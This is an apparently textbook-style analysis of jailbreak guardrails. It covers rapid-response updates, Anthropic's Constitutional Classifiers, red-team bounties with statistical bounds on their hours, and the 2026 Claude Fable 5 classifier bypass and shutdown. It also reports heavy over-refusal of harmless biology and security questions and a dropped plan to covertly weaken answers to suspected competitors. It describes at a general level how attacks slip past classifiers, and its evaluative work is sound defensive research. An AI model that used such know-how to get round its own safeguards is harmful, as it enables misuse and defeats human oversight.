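
### From a new attack to an updated guardrail

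Once monitoring or a red team has found a new attack, the operator can go through an update cycle:

1. Collect examples of the attack and measure how many of them the current guardrail catches.
2. Put some of the examples in the regression set, a collection of past attacks on which the operator tests every new version.
3. Generate variants of the other examples and train the guardrail on them, together with harmless prompts.
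4. Test the new version on the whole regression set and on harmless requests, and release it if it meets both limits.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this approach by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested how few examples a guardrail needs. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then made 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy, and the researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on the results. This cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used modified versions.

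Training the guardrail on the generated variants instead of repeated copies of the single example reduced the attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over both kinds of test attack. The researchers also tried simple text-matching rules, which worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the modified ones.

Training made the guardrail refuse only slightly more harmless prompts. But Peng and colleagues took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, and they acknowledge that the guardrail may have adapted to that source, so false refusals on other traffic could be higher. They also did not test a seventh strategy, so the factor of 15 applies to new versions of attacks the defence had already seen. They think rapid response depends on finding attacks quickly and may not be adequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

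*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) automates more of the cycle. Its guardrail is a very small model, with 137 million parameters. It calculates how far each prompt lies from its training data, treats distant prompts as possible new attacks and updates itself after each one. In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, it identified 95.5% of the jailbreaks as new. Its precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts.

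For each attack type, the developers kept 50 prompts for testing and then updated the guardrail on the others, one at a time. The guardrail reached its best catch rate after a median of two updates, although the hardest type took 38. Its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

The test made this easier than it would be in practice. The guardrail had already flagged all the test's prompts as new, including the 50 kept for testing, so the results leave out attacks it didn't flag. Every update also used a real attack. On live traffic, most prompts that look new would be harmless, and someone would have to label them. A guardrail trained only on attacks in an unfamiliar form may learn to refuse everything in that form, including harmless requests in a less common language. The test couldn't reveal this because its ordinary prompts were short and conventional.

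The developers also updated one guardrail on all ten attack types in turn. It caught every test attack, and they conclude that it remembers earlier types. But they describe testing it on each type only right after the updates for that type. To show that it still caught the first type after learning the tenth, they needed to test it on all ten at the end, as an operator with a regression set would.

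Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, point out that harmful content in ordinary wording may never look new to AdaptiveGuard and so may never trigger an update. Their system has updated a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. The system then generates about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. To reduce the risk that the guardrail will learn to refuse everything in a new disguise or on a new harmful topic, the harmless prompts include harmless requests in that disguise or legitimate questions about that topic.

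An update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The update time seems to be counted from when staff confirm a threat, so it doesn't include the time spent finding the threat. Other systems collect attacks on a schedule. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), for example, can search public datasets and research papers for new jailbreaks every week or month.

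### What an improved score leaves unknown

Suppose the company in the constructed release test goes through this cycle. Its guardrail caught 576 of 600 attacks from families A to F, or 96%. Someone then discovers family G, and the guardrail catches 30 of 100 attacks from it. Adding these attacks to the regression set lowers the score to 606 of 700, or 86.6%. After training on other examples from family G, the guardrail catches 98 of the 100, and the score rises to 674 of 700, or 96.3%.

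The score is now higher than at release, and the guardrail is better at catching family G. But the score doesn't cover family H, which nobody has discovered yet. The company can train the guardrail on each new family in the same way, so the score will recover each time, no matter how badly the guardrail does when a family first appears.

Training on attack family G may improve detection of family H if the two are similar, but it can also make detection slightly worse, as He and colleagues found with an unseen attack family.

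The most relevant figure for family H is the 30% the company measured before training on family G. If the company records this first catch rate for every new family, it will gradually learn how well its guardrail tends to do on unfamiliar attacks. The record will be biased, because the company mostly hears about families whose attacks got through. It will also leave out any family nobody has noticed, and the guardrail may be catching hardly any of those attacks.

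Updating the guardrail quickly raises the live catch rate. Suppose a family like G appears every 30 days and makes up 10% of attacks. By the earlier formula, the live catch rate is 89.4% until the company updates the guardrail. Suppose it is 96% afterwards. If the company finds the family and updates the guardrail within a day, the average over the 30 days is 95.8%. If it takes two weeks to notice the family and another day to update, the average is 92.7%. Cutting the update time from a day to an hour would then raise the average only to 92.9%, so the company would gain far more by noticing new attacks sooner.

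## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, trained from written rules

The update cycle in the previous section can start only after someone notices a new attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to prepare a guardrail for attacks nobody has listed yet. The method starts from a written description of forbidden content, called a constitution. An attacker can disguise a request in countless ways, but a person who wants to make a chemical weapon still needs an answer that explains how, and a guardrail can learn to recognise such answers.

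The constitution published with the paper covers chemical weapons. It forbids help with tasks such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It also allows questions about topics such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, so the earlier question about cleaning products should pass.

### From rules to classifiers

The researchers turn the rules into a guardrail in five steps:

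1. A language model trained without safety refusals writes requests for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes examples in which the first one refused by accident.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes several of these at once.
4. They add a pool of harmless requests written by contractors.
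5. They train two classifiers on the result, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs.

When Anthropic learns of a new danger, it can add a category to the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The list of permitted topics also helps the classifiers catch attacks. In one experiment, adding training examples generated from the list improved robustness by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false refusals within a limit. A classifier trained on few permitted chemistry questions would probably give such questions high scores, so they would have to raise the threshold, and more attacks would then score below it.

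The rules don't include any attacks, but step 3 relies on a list of them. Using more kinds of variation generally raised the catch rate at the same false-refusal rate, so the method may work on new attacks partly because this list is broad.

The output classifier scores an answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer there. During training, the score at token t is

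(1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · max(p₁, …, pₜ)

where pₜ is the classifier's probability at that token. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, only the highest score so far counts, as in real use, where one high score stops the answer for good. The researchers did not train on the maximum from the start because that can make learning unstable.

The classifier sometimes stops an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of those cases the user would already have seen harmful text. Counting those as misses lowers the block rate to about 95.5%.

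### Results on synthetic attacks

The best-known figures come from a version that guards Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the method, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model would have answered. They also increased compute use by 23.7%.

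The 10,000 attacks provide much less information than 10,000 independent attacks would. Sharma and colleagues built them by combining jailbreak techniques and aimed them all at the same ten questions, so the results are correlated, like those for the variants of one template in the release test. The researchers also chose their thresholds to maximise the catch rate on their jailbreak dataset. This will have inflated the reported rate slightly if they measured it on the same attacks.

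A subset of 5,681 used techniques missing from step 3, which makes it more relevant to unlisted attacks. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. The output classifier did better on this subset than on the familiar attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that an unfamiliar request can still produce a familiar kind of harmful answer, which supports the idea behind the method. The second is that the unfamiliar attacks more often confused the guarded model, and its odd answers were easier to detect. This is less encouraging, because an attack that leaves the model's abilities intact would not have that weakness.

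On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic calls the increase statistically insignificant. But a filter can only add refusals, so if both systems handled the same conversations and answers, the increase is real and only its size is uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for 19 in 5,000 is about 0.23% to 0.59%.

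An average over all users also hides how often the filter refuses chemists' harmless questions. The model alone refused 3.6% of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers refused another 3.4%. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. If questions like those made up 1% of traffic, they would add only about 0.26 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. An operator who wants to protect a group like this needs a separate limit on its refusal rate, just as each attack family needs its own minimum catch rate.

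### Red teaming a prototype

The red teaming in the same paper tested an earlier prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 of those invited took an active part over two months. A language model graded each answer against answers from an unguarded model, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high.

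Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports.

One attack appeared to work on everything because a software error let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues left the attack out because the classifiers had worked correctly. That makes sense for judging the classifiers, but on a live service the user would have received the extra text. The grader, by contrast, overstated how much got through. It gave high scores to many answers that contained the expected technical terms but, on manual review, were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers.

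The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74%, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against it. But the participants had written those attacks for the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the new version.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It estimates that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 interactions. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

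Anthropic judged one of the four successful jailbreaks universal and a second borderline, because the second needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two participants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition. Someone who wants the answers would not care about that distinction, so a reader interested in harm might count four successes instead of one.

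Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow it. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who keep triggering them and fix the weakness. Both points are fair, but real attackers have more than a week, and the successes came at the end, when participants had had time to learn. Anthropic did not announce cash prizes until the third day.

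### The 2026 successor

In 2026, Anthropic described a new design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had revealed attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless when read separately. The new classifier reads them together. Anthropic reports that this cut successful jailbreaks in human red teaming by more than half but required 50% more computation.

To reduce those drawbacks, the researchers arranged the checks in two stages. A linear probe, like those in Fomin's experiments, screens every exchange. It reads internal numbers that the guarded model already calculates, so it adds very little computation. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe on every layer needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. The probe averages its scores over several neighbouring tokens so that a single suspicious word does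 not trigger it.

If the averaged score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The probe and the larger classifier tend to miss different attacks, so together they catch more than either does alone.

The researchers ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. So fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges sent to the second stage would have led to a refusal. The probe can raise that many false alarms because users never notice them. For Claude Opus 4, the whole system would add about 1% to computing costs.

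Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. That comparison is too favourable, because the earlier figure came from 5,000 conversations and a filter for chemical weapons alone. The researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed more compute and were easier to break.

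### What counts as a universal jailbreak

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the successor, meaning a single attack that gets answers to all eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight. The result therefore doesn't rule out a jailbreak that works on six or seven questions.

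*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a different threshold, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Seven answers out of eight would exceed that. Its tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic graders with human labels and found that the choice of grader is also an important source of variation in results.

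Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume that a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a partial answer 50%. Their best red teamer got detailed answers to six questions in ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one. The average chance per step is then

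0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with the guarded one. A universal jailbreak would restore the 95% chance of success at every step.

Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker one try at each, but a real attacker can notice a failure and ask again. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that require only one or two answers.

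### Real traffic for the ceiling, synthetic attacks for the floor

Anthropic measured refusals on the requests of real users, but it had to measure the catch rate on attacks made for the purpose. The reason is partly arithmetic. Let π be the share of live requests that are attacks, c the catch rate and f the false-refusal rate. The share of all traffic that the guardrail blocks is then

b = π·c + (1 − π)·f

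An operator can read b from its logs without labelling anything. Blocked attacks add to b, so f is at most b/(1 − π), which is nearly equal to b when attacks are rare.

Suppose b is 0.05% and one request in 10,000 is an attack. Then f is 0.04% if the guardrail catches every attack and 0.05% if it catches none. We can therefore estimate the false-refusal rate quite closely from the logs, but the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

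Measuring refusals on live traffic avoids the main weakness of offline test sets, because real users send harmless requests that no test author would have thought of. The refusal rate will still change if the users change, for instance if more chemists sign up. There is no comparable live measurement of the catch rate.

A second classifier can fill part of the gap. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues have Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. At a 1% false positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. The 78% is measured against that classifier's labels, so misuse that both miss does not affect it. They also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. A low refusal rate would not have revealed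 that misuse.

The published figures also belong to different versions of the system:

| Version | Result on attacks | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours | About 44% |
| Version for chemical weapons | 4.4% of synthetic attacks succeeded | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Public demonstration | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours | No separate figure |
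| 2026 successor | No universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours | 0.05% |

The prototype underwent thousands of hours of red teaming, but the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a different version, so the two results together don't show that either guardrail is both robust and unobtrusive. The successor is the only version in the table with both human red teaming and a low refusal rate on live traffic. Its 0.05% refusal rate depends on how strict Anthropic chooses to make the filters, which can change. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the filters on the later Claude Fable 5 were strict enough to react to the question "What is protein?"

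### What hours without a break can bound

Suppose that red teamers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour of work. The probability of finding none in H hours is e^(−λH). Setting this equal to 0.05, as in the earlier calculation for a test with no misses, gives an upper bound on the rate:

λ = ln 20 / H ≈ 3/H

The prototype's 4,720 hours of testing therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one universal jailbreak per 1,580 hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 4,720 hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At the lower end of that interval, the bound is one per 1,080 hours. For the successor's 1,736 hours, the bound is one per 580.

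These bounds allow a determined attacker a good chance of success. The table shows the highest probability of finding a universal jailbreak that is still compatible with each result:

| Attacker's effort | Prototype (4,720 hours) | Successor (1,736 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 400 hours | 22% | 50% |
| 1,600 hours | 64% | 94% |

Ten people working full-time for four weeks would put in 1,600 hours. The true probabilities may be far lower, but the lack of a break in these tests does not show that they are.

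The hours also don't show that the successor is stronger than the system in the public demonstration. If red teamers could break the successor at the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 1,736 hours about 63% of the time. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence. It was 0.0187 per thousand attempts for the older design and 0.005 for the successor, but the successor's rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

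All these calculations wrongly treat every hour as equal. The prototype's active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, less than the 30 hours it took to find the successor's one high-risk vulnerability. If a universal jailbreak requires months of work by one person who builds on earlier attempts, 183 short efforts may never produce one, however many hours they total.

Testers' skill matters in the same way. If only a tenth of the hours spent on the prototype came from people who could find a universal jailbreak, only 472 hours were relevant, and the bound for such people would be one universal jailbreak per 160 hours. Testers must also want to report what they find. Sharma and colleagues paid participants once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and they acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

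A count of testing hours can become outdated when attackers get better tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a later automated attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, depending on the model. The bounds are not based on attackers with such a program.

Developers can partly compensate by making the test easier for red teams than a real attack would be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving them extra advantages because a malicious actor may put in much more effort than they do.

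The prototype's testers knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed. An ordinary attacker could not count on having either kind of information. It is unknown how many more hours an attacker would need without it, and the same paper acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how the difficulty of an attack relates to overall risk.

Counting only complete successes also ignores partial ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes plotting each red teamer's hours spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled. Such a plot would show the partial progress of a participant who got six answers out of ten, instead of counting it as a failure. The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates them. The extrapolation assumes that real attackers progress much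 as the testers did.

Hours of red teaming also measure only how hard it is to find a jailbreak for the first time, and copying a published one is far easier.

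## Claude Fable 5, bypassed within days of launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with the strictest classifiers it had ever used. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past the classifiers, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When one triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, usually answers instead. This is a mild kind of refusal, since the user still gets an answer.

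### What the bug bounty tested

In its launch post, Anthropic reports that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The number of hours is a rough estimate. In the system card, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic counts about 100,000 attempts in the public part of the bounty and estimates that they took "on the order of 1,000 hours".

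Participants in the public competition made those attempts on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier and a similar probe, rather than on Fable 5. Only a smaller private competition used Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. If each submission took as long as a public attempt, they took about 20 hours in total. By the formula in the previous section, 20 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above one per seven hours, while 1,000 hours rule out a rate above one per 334 hours.

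Participants also had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's own automated attacker could return to earlier points. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* gives its success rate within 400 turns as 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, on mostly simple tasks.

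The public competition produced two jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts, and each worked on a single task. This doesn't establish a catch rate of 99.998%, because one person may make hundreds of attempts while working towards a single jailbreak, and many attempts were probably poor.

Two outside groups tested the launch version of Fable 5. An unnamed partner of Anthropic sent it harmful single requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute, which could test whatever it liked, developed a new jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack by an AI agent, though not reliably for a complete long task.

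Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress at launch. The institute's red-team lead, Xander Davies, also posted about it that day, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The institute cautioned that the hours it spent don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others, because it first had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts.

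### Three weeks offline

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings with senior US officials two days after the launch, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

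The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials called the order a last resort. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had been given 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order contained no details of the threat and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

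The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Amazon's finding is consistent with the bounty's result. Anthropic had built the bounty around offensive tasks such as developing ransomware or taking over a target system, and a participant who got only a list of minor software flaws would not have completed one. A bounty can bring in unexpected methods, but only for reaching the outcomes its organisers chose. Outsiders who set their own goals can reveal that the organisers left out an outcome someone else cares about.

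After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a permanent programme for jailbreak reports on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, and said it was setting up a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock. Since launch, it has also kept all traffic to the model for 30 days, which lets it investigate new jailbreaks in past conversations.

Jailbreak reports still need checking. Kovacs, in SecurityWeek, describes Anthropic's reply to a researcher who claimed in launch week to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic said that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

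Reports also depend on people's willingness to share what they know. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the export controls could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless, and calls this extra strictness a safety margin. The margin raises the false-refusal rate, but a classifier can still block a request whose danger it somewhat underestimates.

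An invented example shows the effect. Suppose an attacker has a disguise that lowers a request's score by 0.3:

| Request | Plain score | Disguised score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash in a program | 0.10 | not needed | Passes | Passes |
| Look for common flaws in a program | 0.35 | 0.05 | Passes | Passes only in disguise |
| Write code that exploits a flaw | 0.75 | 0.45 | Passes only in disguise | Blocked either way |

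At a threshold of 0.5, the disguise lets the attacker get working exploit code. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 limits the attacker to a search for common flaws, which anyone could request openly at 0.5. However, the guardrail then also blocks every honest programmer who asks for this search.

A safety margin helps against attacks that the classifier partly recognises, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum catch rate for new families of attacks. A disguise that lowered scores by 0.6 would get the exploit request through at either threshold. An attack from a family the classifier doesn't recognise at all might score 0.05, and no practical margin would stop it.

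For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates this with a diagram that separates three levels of jailbreak:

| Level | What gets past the classifiers | Anthropic's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to be harmful |
| Narrow harmful | A specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate |
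| Universal | A wide range of harmful behaviours | The most serious |

The diagram has no numbers, so it does not show how many harmless requests fall inside the margin or how strong a disguise has to be to cross it.

### Was the bypass minor?

Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the first row. It mainly argues that weaker models could do what the Amazon report describes. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most and the US response outsized, but acknowledges knowing very little about the details.

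The comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because if researchers try a technique on programs with simple flaws, the model will find simple flaws, and weaker models will find them too. The government also had to consider what the technique might produce on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post describes no test on such targets.

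The exploit demonstration also fits poorly in the "minor" row. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity requests:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block
- high-risk uses that also have a defensive purpose, which they should also block for now
- low-risk uses of this kind, which they often block as part of the margin
- harmless uses, which they block only by mistake or as part of the margin

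Looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can find is in the third category, but developing exploits is in the second. By this list, Fable 5 should have blocked the demonstration, even if it was harmless in practice. Anthropic published the list only after the dispute, so outsiders cannot check how Anthropic would have classified Amazon's finding beforehand.

Another difficulty is that the UK institute's testers described a jailbreak in which an agent carried out several malicious steps, which sounds more serious than an intrusion into the safety margin. The outputs may have been of little use to an attacker, but the institute's short summary is not detailed enough to tell.

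The government's position depends on how capable the underlying model is. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. By that reasoning, a bypass of Fable 5 matters more than the same bypass of a weaker model, because anyone who extends it gains more capability. Anthropic replied that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the government's move "simply cartoonish".

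Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls, so it had no obvious reason to overstate their strength. But Anthropic gives no figures and does not say which attacks CAISI tried. Safeguards can be very strong against most attacks and still have a gap that one outside team finds in two days.

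### Blocked "in over 99% of cases"

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and that, in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) correctly applies the figure to that one technique, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the catch rate on all attacks.

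Like the 98% for family G in the earlier example, this is the catch rate for a single attack family, measured after the developer had trained on that family. It shows that the repair worked, but it is very weak evidence of how well the guardrail would catch the next technique. The catch rate before the repair would be better evidence, but Anthropic has not given it.

It also doesn't give the number of cases tested. As in the release test, supporting a claimed 99% catch rate takes about 300 independent attacks with no misses. Variants of a few examples from Amazon's report would count as far fewer independent attacks than their total number.

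The repair raises the live catch rate in proportion to the technique's share of live attacks. Suppose the old classifiers caught none of these attacks and the new one catches 99%. If the technique accounts for 1% of live attacks, the live catch rate rises by about one percentage point. If enough attackers have switched to it that it accounts for half, the rate rises by almost 50 points. Widespread press coverage of the bypass probably made the larger increase more likely.

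Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them attacks with this technique, and the new classifier raises the false-refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. It would stop 99 more attacks a day and refuse about 10,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every attack stopped. That many refusals could be justified if a successful attack does great damage, but it looks excessive for attacks that any weaker model could help with, as Anthropic believes these were.

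### Who gets refused

At launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts sessions instead of requests and includes justified blocks, so it is not a false-refusal rate. If every session had ten requests and 5% of sessions had a fallback, the share of requests affected could range from 0.5%, if each of those sessions had one fallback, to 5%, if every request in them did. The 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its earlier classifiers was a share of traffic, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much stricter the new classifiers are.

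The average also combines users who never noticed the classifiers with users who ran into them constantly. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even slightly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

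A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how unevenly the refusals fell. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
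| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the choice of subjects. The differences between subjects are much too large to be due to chance. None of the 15 security questions was blocked, but that is too few to show that such questions are safe from refusal, since the true rate could still be as high as 18%. In this test, which ran in the programming tool Claude Code, a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8.

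The test covers only the classifiers in place when it was run, and Anthropic can change them at any time. Understanding AI reports that the question about protein, which triggered a fallback the day after launch, got a normal answer soon afterwards.

Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including school-level ones, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi accepts that argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks users should compare a fallback in 5% of cases with having to use Opus all the time, though he wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

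Other critics objected more to hidden refusals than to the number of refusals. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing competing models, without telling them. Nathan Lambert attacked the plan in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, and within two days Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback. Hidden refusals would have made any refusal ceiling hard to check from outside, because users and independent testers could not have counted them reliably.

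### Fewer biology fallbacks, and no catch rate

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

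Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve harmful purposes. Anthropic gives no catch rate for either the new classifier or the old one.

The 85% reduction in biology fallbacks cannot be used as a catch rate. Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 biology fallbacks a day, 100 of them for real attacks, and the new one causes 15,000. The reduction is 85% whether those 15,000 include all 100 attacks or none of them.

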